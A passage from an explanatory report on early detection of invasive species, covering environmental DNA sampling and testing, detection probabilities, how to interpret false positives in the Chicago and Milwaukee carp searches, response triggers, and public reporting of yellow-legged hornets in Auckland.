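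Migliorini and colleagues conclude that surveys of mature trees in the same area should always accompany new plantings. Young and old trees attract different insects, which supports this advice. Their broader claim to have validated the method for early detection is harder to judge, because they had analysed only part of their collection and had not yet published the species lists.

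## Taking and testing samples of environmental DNA

Inspectors of trees and beehives look for a pest or the damage it does. Surveyors can rarely see either under water, but aquatic animals and plants constantly shed DNA. Fish usually shed it in mucus, faeces and bits of scale, according to The Fisheries Blog's *Fisheries CSI* (2013). Surveyors can filter this environmental DNA (eDNA) out of a few litres of water and test it for one species or for many.

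Researchers first detected an aquatic animal from environmental DNA (eDNA) in 2008, using water samples of only 15 millilitres. An early search for an invader took place near Chicago, where canals connect rivers containing Asian carp to the Great Lakes. Jerde, Mahon and colleagues used two-litre water samples to map how far two species of these carp had advanced (*Sight-unseen detection of rare aquatic species using environmental DNA*, 2011). They found eDNA more sensitive than traditional fish surveys and concluded that the Great Lakes were at imminent risk of invasion.

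One traditional method is electrofishing, in which a crew stuns fish with an electric current and nets them. Comparing electrofishing fairly with DNA sampling is hard when fish are rare. If a water sample is positive but the crew catches nothing, the crew may have missed the fish, or the DNA may have come from somewhere else. One alternative is to measure how much DNA a fish sheds and how far the DNA travels, then calculate how often a sample should detect the fish.

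### Shedding, transport and decay

Wilcox, McKelvey and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding environmental DNA detection probabilities*, studied the detection of brook trout from environmental DNA at 49 sites on 16 small streams in Montana. The brook trout is a North American fish that is invasive in many other places. At each site they took water samples at the top and bottom of a stretch about 100 metres long, then electrofished the stretch to estimate the number of trout.

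They estimated that each fish added 495 copies of the target DNA to the water per second, and that 63% of the DNA remained in the water after each 100 metres. The concentration at a sampling point is then

fish × 495 × 0.63^(d/100) / flow

where d is the distance to the fish in metres and the flow is in litres per second. Suppose five trout are 200 metres upstream in a stream that carries 65 litres per second. They shed 2,475 copies per second, about 40% of which reach the sampling point, so each litre there contains about 15 copies.

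Individual fish shed DNA at very different rates. When Wilcox and colleagues kept single trout in tanks, the median rate was 990 DNA copies per second, and the middle 90% of fish ranged from 115 to 3,084. Heavier fish did not shed noticeably more. Stress from handling may have raised the rates in the tanks.

In the Montana streams, the average DNA particle travelled about 270 metres before it was lost from the water. In two smaller streams in Massachusetts, the median estimates were 74 and 145 metres. Other studies have detected DNA up to 12 kilometres from its source, so a positive sample from a river may not show where the animal is.

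Wilcox and colleagues think most of the loss came from particles settling on the stream bed. DNA usually takes hours or days to break down, but the water covered 100 metres in a few minutes. In still water, eDNA can stay close to its source. *Guidance for environmental DNA sampling design and effort*, by Jerde, Welsh and colleagues, cites a study of a Japanese bay in which DNA concentrations reflected the amount of fish within 10 to 150 metres.

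According to the same guidance, DNA persists for 10 to 58 days in cold, alkaline water with little ultraviolet light, but may last less than two days in natural conditions. A positive water sample therefore usually points to a recent source. DNA may last longer in sediment, and *Analysis of environmental DNA from sediments for detection of invasive dreissenid mussels* (Passamaneck, 2022) suggests testing sediment from lakes that crews rarely visit. However, older DNA is weaker evidence that the animals are still there.

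### Choosing the site and season

Jerde, Welsh and colleagues recommend searching for a rare species by sampling its preferred habitat near likely points of entry. In a later search for carp around the Great Lakes, surveyors concentrated on water just below dams and other barriers, where fish moving upstream would have to stop.

The best season to sample depends on the species and the water. Spawning fish release eggs and sperm, which can sharply raise the amount of DNA. High water dilutes DNA but can also carry it farther. In *Temperature-dependent spatial and seasonal distribution patterns of the invasive zebra mussel*, Muha, Garcia De Leaniz and colleagues (2025) used eDNA to study how the mussel's distribution in an artificial lake varied with temperature and season.

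A survey for many species has to compromise on when to sample. For *Multi-species eDNA as a screening tool to facilitate early detection and eradication* (2025), Flitcroft, Penaluna and colleagues sampled six large water bodies in Oregon every two weeks from June to October 2018. They found the most target species in rivers in June, in the reservoir in August and in lakes in October. They suggest late August to early September for a programme that covers all three. These dates come from one year and only one reservoir, so they may not hold elsewhere.

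### Collecting and filtering water

Flitcroft and colleagues filled six half-litre bags from the shore at each site and pumped the water through a filter with pores 0.45 micrometres wide. The samplers worked from docks where possible. When they had to wade, they entered downstream of the sampling point so that DNA on their boots would not drift into the bags. They cleaned their equipment with bleach to destroy DNA and used a separate disinfectant to avoid spreading live organisms between sites.

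Finer filters catch smaller particles but clog sooner, which limits how much water they can filter. Most brook trout DNA is in particles about 1 to 10 micrometres across, so Wilcox and colleagues could use pores of 1.5 micrometres and filter five litres per sample, changing the filter up to twice if it clogged. Jerde, Welsh and colleagues advise testing different filters in the local water before the survey, because mud and algae vary so much.

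DNA continues to break down after collection. The Oregon team kept its filters on ice and froze them within six hours. The Montana team dried its filters with silica beads, which kept the DNA stable at air temperature for at least two weeks. Drying is useful at sites far from a freezer.

At each site, surveyors also need a field blank, a sample of DNA-free water that they filter with the same equipment. If the blank tests positive, something has contaminated the equipment or the filter. Wilcox and colleagues found trout DNA in two of their 31 blanks and discarded the results from both sites. They then increased the bleach in their cleaning solution from 20% to 50% and later switched to sterile, single-use kits. They saw no further contamination.

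### Extraction and qPCR

In the laboratory, a technician breaks open the cells on the filter, separates the DNA from other material and dissolves it in a small amount of liquid. Wilcox and colleagues extracted DNA from half of each filter and stored the other half. They used about 12% of the liquid in their tests, so each result was based on only about 6% of the captured DNA, equivalent to about 0.3 litres of the original five-litre sample.

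Laboratories usually test for a single species with quantitative PCR (qPCR). The technician adds primers, short pieces of DNA that match a sequence in the target species. Each cycle of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies of that sequence, and a fluorescent signal grows as the copies increase. The fewer copies the sample contains at the start, the more cycles the signal takes to appear.

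To check for substances that block the reaction, Wilcox and colleagues added a known amount of other DNA to each sample. If the signal from the added DNA appeared at least one cycle late, they treated the sample as partly blocked. They would expect a one-cycle delay if half of the added DNA were missing, so the check is quite strict. Repeating the extraction with a smaller piece of filter solved the problem in every affected sample.

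Digital PCR divides the reaction into thousands of tiny portions, most of which contain one copy of the target or none. The machine counts the portions that give a signal instead of measuring how soon the signal appears. Partial blocking therefore affects the result less, and Wilcox and colleagues cite evidence that digital PCR can be more sensitive than qPCR in water containing these substances.

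Different laboratories usually agree on whether a sample contains the target DNA. *A round-robin evaluation of the repeatability and reproducibility of environmental DNA assays* (Sepulveda, Hutchins and colleagues, 2020) compared tests for zebra and quagga mussels. Detection results were 91% repeatable within laboratories and tests, and 92% reproducible between them. Estimates of the number of DNA copies were neither precise nor accurate, so an agency can have more confidence in a report that mussel DNA is present than in an estimate of how much there is.

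### Metabarcoding

qPCR can find only the species for which someone has designed primers. Metabarcoding instead uses primers that match a whole group of organisms, and compares the resulting sequences with a reference library. Flitcroft and colleagues used 48 primers for fish, crayfish, molluscs, plants and other groups. They obtained 489 million pairs of sequence reads, of which 281 million passed quality checks and 148 million could be matched to a species or broader group.

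In metabarcoding, the laboratory reads the DNA sequence, so it can often tell a target species from a close relative whose DNA the primers have also copied. qPCR depends on primers specific enough not to copy the relative's DNA. But metabarcoding can assign DNA to the wrong sample. Technicians attach a short code to the DNA from each sample, then sequence many samples together, and sometimes a code ends up on DNA from another sample. Estimates of the share of data affected on machines like the one in the Oregon study range from 0.2% to 6%.

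### Deciding which results count as positive

Laboratories usually test each water sample several times with qPCR, and they need a rule for mixed results. Suppose a sample contains so little target DNA that each of three reactions has a 50% chance of detecting it. The laboratory will report the species 87.5% of the time if it requires one positive reaction, and 50% of the time if it requires two.

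Requiring two of the three reactions to be positive, instead of just one, reduces false positives. If each reaction has an independent 1% chance of a false signal, the overall chance falls from about 3% to 0.03%. The stricter rule protects much less against contamination in the field, because all three reactions use DNA from the same filter. An agency can guard against that by requiring a second positive sample, collected separately.

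For metabarcoding, Flitcroft and colleagues based their rule on the number of reads. They ranked the read counts for each combination of species, primer and sample, and discarded the smallest counts, which together made up 0.6% of all reads. This removed counts below 81. They classed counts from 81 to about 363, where the cumulative share reached 1%, as low detections that needed confirmation, and higher counts as positive. These cut-offs apply only to that sequencing run. A new species that is really present might also leave so little DNA that its reads are discarded.

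Two sites had low detections of DNA from quagga mussels, which nobody has conclusively documented in Oregon. The team returned in 2023 and found neither larvae nor DNA. If mussels had been present, they would have had five years to spread, so an agency using this method for early detection would need to follow up much sooner.

### How well one sample detects trout

The chance of detection depends on how many copies of the DNA reach the test. In the example of five trout 200 metres upstream, the water contains 15 copies per litre and the laboratory tests the equivalent of 0.3 litres, so an average of 4.5 copies enter the reactions. Wilcox and colleagues assumed that each copy has an 80% chance of producing a signal, which means that 3.6 copies are expected to produce one. If copies are randomly distributed, the chance that none does, and the trout are missed, is e^(-3.6), or about 3%. With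 a one-litre sample, it would be 48%.

The same model gives the chance of detecting trout scattered at random along a stream. It conservatively counts only fish within 300 metres upstream. In the table below, the first column of results is for one five-litre water sample. The electrofishing columns assume a crew has a 70% chance of catching each fish. The figures for 300 metres extend the model's calculation for 100 metres.

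| Trout density | One water sample | Electrofishing 100 metres | Electrofishing 300 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per kilometre | 18% | 7% | 19% |
| 1 per 100 metres | 87% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 per 100 metres | Over 99% | 88% | Over 99% |

In this model, a water sample is about as sensitive as electrofishing the whole 300 metres upstream of it. The advantage of eDNA is that surveyors only have to filter five litres of water at one point.

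At one trout per kilometre, there is a 26% chance that any trout is within the 300 metres, so in the model more samples from the same point can't raise the chance of detection above 26%. Fifteen samples at least 300 metres apart would raise it to about 95%.

The 18% and 99% figures are the model's predictions, because nobody sampled streams known to have exactly those densities. The field results are encouraging, though. Wilcox and colleagues detected trout DNA at every site where electrofishing found trout. They also detected it at six sites where electrofishing found none, all on streams where people had caught trout elsewhere. The model may still overestimate the chance of detection, because DNA often clumps instead of spreading evenly through the water.

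### Zebra and quagga mussels

Zebra and quagga mussels are small freshwater invaders that clog water pipes and smother native species. Agencies in the western United States look for their microscopic larvae by towing a fine net through at least 1,000 litres of water and examining the catch under a microscope. Hutchins, Sepulveda and Birch estimate in *Invasive species eDNA Biomonitoring Research → Operation* that 74 to 149 plankton tow samples or 2 to 30 eDNA samples are needed for a 95% chance of detecting rare mussels.

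The formula for repeated samples gives p, the probability per sample. The last three rows come from *Using environmental DNA to extend the window of early detection* (Sepulveda, Amberg and Hanson, 2019), a study at Tiber Reservoir in Montana. These rows show the largest number of samples needed at any site in each month.

| Survey | Samples for a 95% chance | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton tows, rare mussels | 74 to 149 | 4% to 2% |
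| eDNA, rare mussels | 2 to 30 | 78% to 10% |
| eDNA, Tiber Reservoir, June | 27 | 11% |
| eDNA, Tiber Reservoir, July | 14 | 19% |
| eDNA, Tiber Reservoir, October | 34 | 8% |

The October result is slightly worse than the upper figure of 30, but the two ranges are otherwise consistent. The mussels were probably easiest to detect in July because the water was warm enough for them to breed.

The figures for plankton tows are less certain. In *An initial assessment of plankton tow detection probabilities for dreissenid mussels*, Winder, Sepulveda and Hoegh (2022) analysed surveys from across the central and western United States. They used an occupancy model, which compares repeated samples from the same place to estimate both the chance that a species is present and the chance that a sample detects it if it is. The estimated chance of detection ranged from 10% to 86% depending on the size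 of the water body, but these data included heavily infested lakes. In lakes with fewer mussels, the chance of detection was close to zero.

The range of 74 to 149 could therefore be too low for a very recent arrival, since a p of 1% would require 299 samples. Each sample combines several tows from one location, so the number of tows would be even higher.

Agencies took an average of about 7 to 10 samples per water body each season, according to Winder's *An Investigation of Study Design and Prior Selection in Bayesian Occupancy Models* (2025). If each sample has a 2% to 4% chance of detecting the mussels, eight samples have only a 15% to 28% chance. *Early detection monitoring for larval dreissenid mussels*, by Counihan and Bollens, used a different method to study four reservoirs in the Pacific Northwest and also concluded that the sampling effort was too low to detect rare larvae reliably.

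These results suggest that eDNA is more sensitive than plankton tows, but they don't come from a direct comparison in the same lakes. The eDNA estimates from Tiber Reservoir also measure the chance of finding mussel DNA, which may differ from the chance of finding mussels. Officials had found larvae there in autumn 2016, but Montana Public Radio (2018) reported that the state and its partners found none the following summer. Nobody knows how many mussels, if any, were in the reservoir when Sepulveda and colleagues sampled it.

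Some evidence suggests that the test itself worked properly. A second laboratory confirmed the results for some of the samples. All the samples from waters on Montana's Flathead Reservation, where nobody has ever found the mussels, were negative, and all those from infested parts of the upper Mississippi were positive.

Agencies can also combine the two methods by testing the contents of a plankton net for DNA. Miller, Amish and colleagues found that this improved detection of zebra mussels in recently infested lakes (*High-volume plankton tow net sampling improves eDNA detection of invasive zebra mussels*). A net concentrates larvae and other particles from far more water than a fine filter can take. Programmes that already tow nets for microscopy could add a DNA test without collecting another type of field sample.

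### Replicates and missed species

Surveys often take only one to three water samples at a site, but Flitcroft and colleagues recommend at least six. Of the 88 positive results for fish in their study, 81 came from no more than three of the six samples. If each sample has a one in three chance of detecting a species, three samples will detect it 70% of the time and six will detect it 91%. The team never took more than six samples at once, so the study can't show how many more species a seventh or eighth would have detected.

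Even with six samples on each of ten visits, the survey missed some species known to live in the same water bodies. It did not detect sunfish in Cow Creek, golden clams in Tahkenitch Lake or two bankside plants, yellow flag iris and purple loosestrife. The earlier records did not give exact locations, so some of these species may have been far from the sampling points. The plants may also have shed little DNA into the water, or the primers may have failed to copy it.

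Animals that spend part of their time on land can also be hard to detect with eDNA. The Oregon team detected bullfrogs less often than it expected. Rose and Wademan (2019) compared eDNA with trapping for two invasive watersnakes at 91 sites in California and concluded that traditional methods can be more likely to detect some species. They recommend testing both methods on the target species before choosing one.

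Flitcroft and colleagues found DNA from a mussel at Tahkenitch Lake but could not identify the species because the reference library did not include its sequence. The closest match was a species from elsewhere in the United States, but only 85.5% of the sequence agreed, which suggests that the two are fairly distant relatives. The mussel could be a new invader or an undescribed native species.

The choice of gene can also limit how precisely a test identifies a species. One gene was very sensitive for detecting crayfish but could not distinguish closely related species, while another could distinguish them but detected crayfish less often. A survey that uses only the first gene might detect crayfish without showing whether they are native or invasive.

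Finding an extremely rare species takes so many samples that Jerde, Welsh and colleagues advise agencies to shrink the search area until they can afford the number required.

### Faster tests, RNA and land animals

Sending filters to a laboratory can delay a response by days or weeks. Some portable tests copy DNA at a constant temperature, so they don't need the machine that heats and cools samples for qPCR. Surveyors can use these tests beside the water, but they still have to extract the DNA and avoid contamination. Hutchins and colleagues are also working with automatic samplers, which can collect water more often and more consistently than a visiting crew.

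Surveyors can also test for RNA, which living cells use to make proteins. RNA generally breaks down faster than DNA, so RNA from the target species is better evidence that the source is alive or was very recently. However, there may be less RNA to find, and it needs more careful handling. Lance and Carr (2012), in *Detecting eDNA of Invasive Dreissenid Mussels*, explored a chemical treatment for separating the DNA of live mussel larvae from that of dead cells.

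On land, surveyors can rinse leaves or fruit and filter the water, wipe bark with a damp roller, or draw air through a filter. Rinsing and wiping collect DNA only from the surfaces a surveyor reaches, whereas a river carries DNA from upstream to the sampling point. A positive result from these methods therefore gives a more precise location than one from a river, but a survey needs many more sampling points to cover the same area.

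## Deciding what a positive DNA result means

A positive test shows that the laboratory copied a DNA sequence that matches the target species, but the species may not live where surveyors took the sample. Agencies have to judge how likely each positive is to be true, and often have to decide what to do before they can find out.

### Positives without a living population

Contamination is one cause of false positives. In November 2011, the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) tested water in Chicago for silver and bighead carp, the two Asian carp species that Jerde and colleagues had tracked towards the Great Lakes. USACE's *ECALS Milestone Report* (2012) describes two control samples that should have contained no carp DNA but tested positive for both species. Staff suspected that a splash between tubes or a dirty pipette tip had contaminated one of them.

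A test can also respond to a similar sequence from another species. *Navigating uncertainty in environmental DNA detection of a nuisance marine macroalga* (Nichols, Fraiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a qPCR test for a seaweed that smothers Hawaiian coral reefs. The researchers designed 16 primer pairs and tried the best four on DNA from close relatives. Only one pair copied the seaweed's DNA without copying a relative's. A laboratory can test only the relatives it knows about and can obtain, so the researchers also sequenced the copied DNA to confirm what it was.

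The DNA often comes from the target species even though no live animal shed it at the site. Boats, fishing nets and birds that eat carp can carry it from infested water. Amy McGovern of the US Fish and Wildlife Service told WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, that carp DNA can still be detected in a bird's droppings after eight days in its gut. DNA from dead fish in markets and kitchens can also reach the water through drains. Better laboratory work prevents contamination, but it can't remove DNA that was already in the water when the sample was taken.

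### The probability that a positive is true

Suppose a species occupies 1% of sites, a survey detects it at 80% of those, and 2% of empty sites also test positive. Of 10,000 sites, 100 are occupied and 80 of these test positive. Another 198 positives come from the 9,900 empty sites. A single positive therefore has about a 29% chance (80 out of 278) of coming from an occupied site.

If the agency surveys all 278 sites again, 64 of the 80 occupied sites should test positive a second time. If the second result is independent of the first, only about four of the 198 empty sites will. About 94% of the sites that test positive twice would then be occupied.

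The two results are not independent if something at the site keeps producing false positives. For example, a drain that releases carp DNA every week will probably cause a second positive too. The table shows how the result changes with the share of false positives that come from lasting sources like this, assuming these sources give a positive every time.

| False positives with a lasting source | Chance that the species is present after two positives |
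|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 39% |
| All | 24% |

In the last row, the second positive adds nothing. The figure is slightly below 29% because the second survey misses some occupied sites but detects the DNA from every drain. Catching a live fish is much better evidence than a third water sample, since DNA from a drain can't explain a live fish.

A positive result is also more convincing where the species was already likely to be present. If it occupied half the sites, a single positive would be correct 98% of the time. However, sites close to a known population may receive more stray DNA carried by boats and birds, which would raise the false positive rate.

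A negative second survey lowers the chance that the species is present from 29% to about 8%, still well above the original 1%. Michigan faced this situation in 2023, when one of 220 water samples from the St. Joseph River tested positive for silver carp, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Environmental DNA from invasive silver carp found in Michigan river* (2023). Repeat samples were negative, but Outdoor News (2023) reported that the state would keep monitoring the river.

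The 2% in this example is the false positive rate for a whole survey. Large surveys need a much lower rate for each sample. If each of 220 samples had a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the survey would still have a 20% chance of at least one.

### Bubbly Creek

The Army Corps runs electric barriers at Romeoville, 37 miles from Lake Michigan, to stop carp in the Illinois River from reaching the lake through Chicago's canals. The Fish and Wildlife Service regularly tests the water on the lake side of the barriers for carp DNA.

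In September 2019, crews fished these waters for two weeks and found no silver or bighead carp. From 8 to 10 October, the Service collected 414 water samples. Of these, 49 contained silver carp DNA and 27 contained bighead carp DNA, far more than in earlier surveys. The positive samples came from Bubbly Creek, a branch of the Chicago River. These figures come from *Asian carp sampling and assessment effort planned for November 4-15* (2019), by the ACRCC (now the ICRCC), a committee of American and Canadian agencies that coordinates work against the carp.

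The laboratory reported its results on 30 October. Staff collected another 172 samples from the creek on 29 and 30 October, and 100 of these contained DNA from one or both species, according to ACRCC's *No Asian carp found in two-week sampling of Bubbly Creek* (2019). The agencies decided to fish intensively in and around the creek for two weeks, much as they would have after catching a live carp.

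Crews caught nearly 600 fish in the first week. Near-record cold delayed the second week until 18 November (ACRCC, *No Asian carp found in follow up sampling*, 2019). They caught another 1,693 that week. Altogether they visited 331 sites, set more than 21 miles of nets and spent nearly 40 hours electrofishing, but found no silver or bighead carp. The Army Corps also cancelled planned tests that would have required it to switch off two of its barriers.

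By the rule of three, a catch of about 2,300 fish with no carp puts an upper limit of roughly 0.13% on carp's share of the catchable fish. The crews could easily have missed a few, especially as sparse carp are hard to catch with nets or electricity. The creek provided stronger evidence against live carp, because crews found no live fish of any kind where the DNA had been detected and the water there was unlikely to support them.

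Sewage was a more plausible source. During the second round of sampling, biologists saw a combined sewer overflow begin, releasing rainwater and sewage into the river. Undark's *Even with DNA Detection, Asian Carp Continue to Evade Scientists* reports that the pump station responsible is near Chinatown, where people buy and eat carp. Kevin Irons of the Illinois Department of Natural Resources told WCMU (2019) that bloody ice from deliveries of dead fish can get into the sewers.

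The Army Corps had tested this idea in June 2012 at a storm sewer that runs through an area with Asian fish markets and restaurants. Staff first flushed the sewer with water from a fire hydrant, and nine of 20 samples from the outfall already contained silver carp DNA. They then tipped in ice from a cooler that had held carp fillets, and all 20 outfall samples tested positive for both species. In the waterway outside, two of 20 samples were positive an hour later, three after a day and none after a week.

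After the 2019 search, investigators found carp DNA in all four sewer lines they tested. This makes sewage the most likely explanation, although it doesn't rule out a live carp elsewhere in the river. The two rounds of positives at Bubbly Creek were about three weeks apart, longer than the DNA lasted in the 2012 trial. But a sewer that regularly receives waste from fish markets can release more DNA whenever it overflows, so the second round only weakly confirmed the first.

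### Two isolated positives in Milwaukee

The Milwaukee River flows into Lake Michigan about 90 miles north of Chicago. In June 2021, one of 100 samples from the river system tested positive for bighead carp DNA. Wisconsin DNR's *eDNA from invasive carp identified in Milwaukee River* (2021) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service collected another 150 samples in September. One contained DNA from either bighead or silver carp, and crews then searched for the fish with nets and electrofishing.

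Two positives among 250 samples are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same survey detects other fish. For *Placing environmental DNA monitoring for new detections into perspective* (2025), Erickson, DeHaan and colleagues therefore retested the 2021 and 2022 samples for four species already known to be in the river.

| Fish | Status in the river | Sampling rounds with DNA, out of four |
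|---|---|---|
| Common carp | Fairly common | 4 |
| Gizzard shad | Fairly common | 3 |
| Burbot | Fairly rare | 2 |
| Grass carp | Fairly rare, recent invader | 2 |
| Bighead or silver carp | Unknown | 2, with one positive sample each |

The retest showed that the survey could detect even rare fish, and that bighead and silver carp DNA was at least as rare as grass carp DNA. This makes a large population of either species unlikely, but either a few live fish or a few bird droppings could produce such a result.

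The Service found no DNA from the two carp between 2015 and 2020, or in either round in 2022. The 2022 results are reassuring but not conclusive, since the survey missed even the fairly common gizzard shad in one of four rounds. Erickson and colleagues recommend monitoring over several years to see whether positives recur. Retesting stored samples is a useful first step because it requires no new fieldwork.

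### Acting before confirmation

Christopher Jerde, who helped develop the carp test, argues in Undark that the method is sound but the response is often too slow. He says agencies sometimes return two months after a positive sample to try to catch a fish, which may have swum away by then. Laboratory delays make this worse. The Army Corps learned on 17 November 2009 of positive samples collected on 23 September and 1 October, according to Illinois-Indiana Sea Grant. Agencies that require a captured animal are also more likely to miss the smallest populations, which are the hardest to catch but the easiest to eradicate.

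The case against acting on DNA alone is that false alarms waste money and damage trust. After researchers found carp DNA unexpectedly close to Lake Michigan, the state of Michigan sued Illinois to close two locks near Chicago, which could have devastated the city's shipping industry. The locks stayed open, and the carp have not established a population in the Great Lakes. Adam Sepulveda of the US Geological Survey compares a DNA test to a smoke detector, which can go off because of burnt toast. He says the early disputes over carp made many fisheries managers slow to adopt the method.

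Whether an agency should respond at once or check the result first depends on the cost of the response and the harm a delay would do. Suppose a response costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of damage if the species is present. If the chance that it is present is 29%, responding at once has an average net benefit of about $0.9 million. If the agency instead spends $50,000 on an independent check with the same error rates as the DNA survey, and responds only if the check is positive, the average net benefit rises to about $1.8 million, assuming the delay does no harm.

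Waiting is no longer better if the delay means the response prevents about 38% less damage. If the response costs only $1 million, a reduction of about 6% is enough. Agencies therefore have good reason to start cheap measures immediately and wait for confirmation before starting expensive ones. They should be especially cautious about measures they cannot reverse, such as poisoning a river.

Sepulveda, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Using structured decision making to evaluate potential management responses*, worked with managers and other interested groups on a similar choice about what to do if tests found zebra or quagga mussel DNA at Jordanelle Reservoir in Utah. The options ranged from doing nothing to intensive and expensive control.

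The "delayed containment" option did best. Staff would immediately try to confirm the result by a method other than DNA, and then inspect every boat leaving the reservoir to keep mussels from reaching other waters. This option had the lowest downside risk and the highest potential gain, and remained the best when the team varied its assumptions. The search for mussels also increased public support, because it showed that managers would check before imposing restrictions.

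The detections were hypothetical, so the analysis reflects what the participants expected and valued. No one has tested the plan against a real invasion there. The result also depends on how the species spreads. Boat inspections can protect other lakes even if nobody can remove the mussels from the reservoir, but they would do much less to contain carp, which can swim to new waters.

### Triggers agreed in advance

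Chicago's agencies once had a rule that three consecutive rounds of positive DNA results triggered an intensive search. Northern Public Radio's *No Asian carp found in Lake Calumet after 3-day search* (2012) describes one such search. Crews searched the North Shore Channel under the same rule that October, according to ACRCC's *Asian Carp Regional Coordinating Committee to Intensify Monitoring*. A sewer that regularly releases carp DNA could trigger a search as easily as a population of carp could. Since 2013, DNA results have not automatically triggered a response.

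The current rules are in ICRCC's *Upper Illinois Waterway Contingency Response Plan* (2025). Evidence that carp have reached a new place can come from a captured fish, a sighting that trained biologists confirm, or a signal from a fish carrying a transmitter. Managers then use a table to classify the finding as no change, a moderate change or a significant change from conditions in 2015. The classification depends on the stretch of water, the life stage (eggs and larvae, small fish or large fish) and whether that stage is rare, common or abundant there.

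For each level, the plan lists possible actions, the agencies responsible and the time needed to start. Changes to how the barriers operate can start in about a day, and extra netting in one to seven days. The actions are only recommendations, because each agency keeps its own legal powers. The agencies can also respond to evidence that isn't on the list, as they did at Bubbly Creek.

Scheduling DNA sampling shortly before a planned fishing survey can provide a quick check on the results. ICRCC's *2026 Monitoring and Response Plan for the Illinois Waterway* (2026) schedules sampling this way before each of two large annual surveys, so crews fish the same waters soon afterwards whatever the DNA results are.

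An agency that wants to use DNA results in its decisions could agree on a schedule like the one below before it starts sampling. The steps draw on the cases above, but the deadlines are illustrative and would depend on the species and the laboratory.

| Result | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive | Check the blanks, retest stored material, sequence the copied DNA and alert partner agencies | 3 days |
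| One positive that passes these checks | Resample the site and nearby water, test for a known local species, and look for drains, boats or markets that could supply DNA | 2 weeks |
| Positives on separate dates, or many at once | Search with nets, traps or divers, test suspected sources of DNA, and begin cheap containment such as boat inspections | 1 week |
| A live animal | Begin delimitation and the full response | Immediately |
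| No further positives and no live animals | Return to routine surveys, but sample the site again | Next season |

The last row matters because an agency without an agreed stopping point may keep searching when it is very unlikely to find anything, or stop early because the search has become embarrassing.

### Recent results from Chicago

ICRCC's *2025 Interim Summary Report* lists 1,040 DNA samples from the lake side of the barriers in 2025, including 96 blanks. In both spring and autumn, about 1% of the water samples from Lake Calumet and from a marina on the Little Calumet River were positive. All the samples from the Grand Calumet River were negative. The ICRCC attributes the low background of positives to a combination of sources, and the Fish and Wildlife Service is still investigating birds as a possible source.

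All 100 samples from a control lake were also negative. This is only weak evidence that laboratory contamination didn't cause the background. If contamination affected 1% of samples, there would still be a 37% chance that all 100 would be negative.

Since 2010, crews have caught only three silver or bighead carp in the Chicago waterways above the barriers, in 2010, 2017 and 2022, so live fish may account for an occasional positive. But low levels of carp DNA have appeared there for years without signs of an established population, so another year at about 1% is little cause for alarm. The long record also made it obvious that the Bubbly Creek results were unusual.

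The fishing survey in May 2026 found no silver or bighead carp either. Crews electrofished at 280 locations and set 50 miles of nets at another 440, according to ICRCC's *No silver or bighead carp found during intensive monitoring* (2026). Farther downstream, receivers detected a silver carp with a transmitter just below the Brandon Road lock on 10 May and again on 28 May. Monitoring and Response Work Group's *Monthly Activity Updates* (2026) reports that a crew electrofished the approach to the lock for 32 minutes on 26 May and caught no carp. The fish may have moved away for a time, but a short search can also easily miss a single carp.

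On 14 August, Illinois announced a catch of about 700 young silver carp in the Marseilles Pool, 80 miles from Lake Michigan. SeafoodSource's *Great Lakes groups call for resumption of barrier project* reports that nobody had found carp of that size so far upriver since monitoring began in 2010. *Young carp found farther north in Illinois River* (Loos, 2026) reports that the agencies responded by monitoring more intensively. A standard DNA test would probably not have revealed the young carp, because adults were already common in that stretch and the test can't distinguish adult DNA from juvenile DNA.

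## Running a reporting system for the public

Unlike crews who search for carp, a resident who comes across a new species usually doesn't know what to look for or whom to tell. For public reporting to work, someone must find the organism, notice that it is unusual, know where to report it and send evidence that a specialist can use. The agency must then identify the organism and act.

### Where reports get lost

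Suppose 50 people pass within sight of the first nest of a new hornet. Each has a 10% chance of noticing something unusual, and 30% of those who notice report it. Of the reports, 60% contain usable evidence, and the agency correctly identifies and acts on 90% of those. The chance that any one passer-by's report leads to a detection is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 1.6%. By the formula for repeated samples, the chance that at least one of the 50 leads to a detection is 56%.

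| Change to the example | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| No change | 56% |
| Twice as many people notice the nest | 81% |
| Twice as many of those who notice report it | 81% |
| Every report contains usable evidence | 75% |
| The agency acts correctly on every usable report | 60% |
| Only five people pass the nest | 8% |

The numbers are invented, but in general the steps that fail most often leave the most room for improvement. Better identification adds little when nine in ten people walk past without noticing anything. The calculation also assumes that the 50 people succeed or fail independently. If nobody answers the hotline, or a specialist mistakes the species for a common one, all their reports fail together.

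### A resident's report in Glenfield

The yellow-legged hornet, an Asian species, hunts honeybees at hive entrances. It reached France in 2004 and has since spread through much of Europe. In 2025, people spotted two males in the Auckland suburbs of Grafton and Albany. Then a resident of Glenfield, on the city's North Shore, reported a queen starting a nest, the first queen found in New Zealand. Officials removed the nest on 17 October, according to KVH's *Yellow-legged hornet found nesting in Auckland* (2025).

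According to the New Zealand Department of Conservation's page *Yellow-legged hornet*, experts trace the hornets to a single fertilised queen. She probably arrived in late 2024 or early 2025, perhaps in a shipping container, according to New Zealand Geographic's *We're going on a hornet hunt*. Her nest grew unnoticed for a whole season and produced dozens of new queens. The resident's report was therefore the first detection of a queen, but it came one generation after the hornets arrived.

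The two males were an earlier warning. Lester (2025), in *NZ now has a narrow window to stop the Asian yellow-legged hornet*, reports that they were old and slow and were found in winter. A male cannot start a nest, but colonies produce males and new queens at the same stage, so an old male in winter may come from a colony that has already released its queens. Such a male could also have travelled alone in cargo, and two insects provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

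In spring, a queen hornet builds a small nest, often somewhere low such as under the eaves of a house. Her workers later build a much larger one, usually high in a tree. Crews in Auckland found one nest 18 metres up and others inside house walls, under the eaves of a pub and in a piece of dumped polystyrene. By late summer, residents and beekeepers are more likely to see a worker looking for food than its nest.

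### Reports, searches and radio tags

Biosecurity New Zealand, part of the Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI), published running totals throughout the response. The table combines figures from its statements, Rural News Group and RNZ's *More yellow-legged hornet queens found in Auckland* (2026). The notification counts are minimums, and most notifications turned out to be about other insects.

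| Date | Public notifications | Queens found | Nests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 | 10 | 7 |
| End of November 2025 | 4,000 | 27 | 17 |
| Christmas 2025 | 6,870 | 38 | At least 25 |
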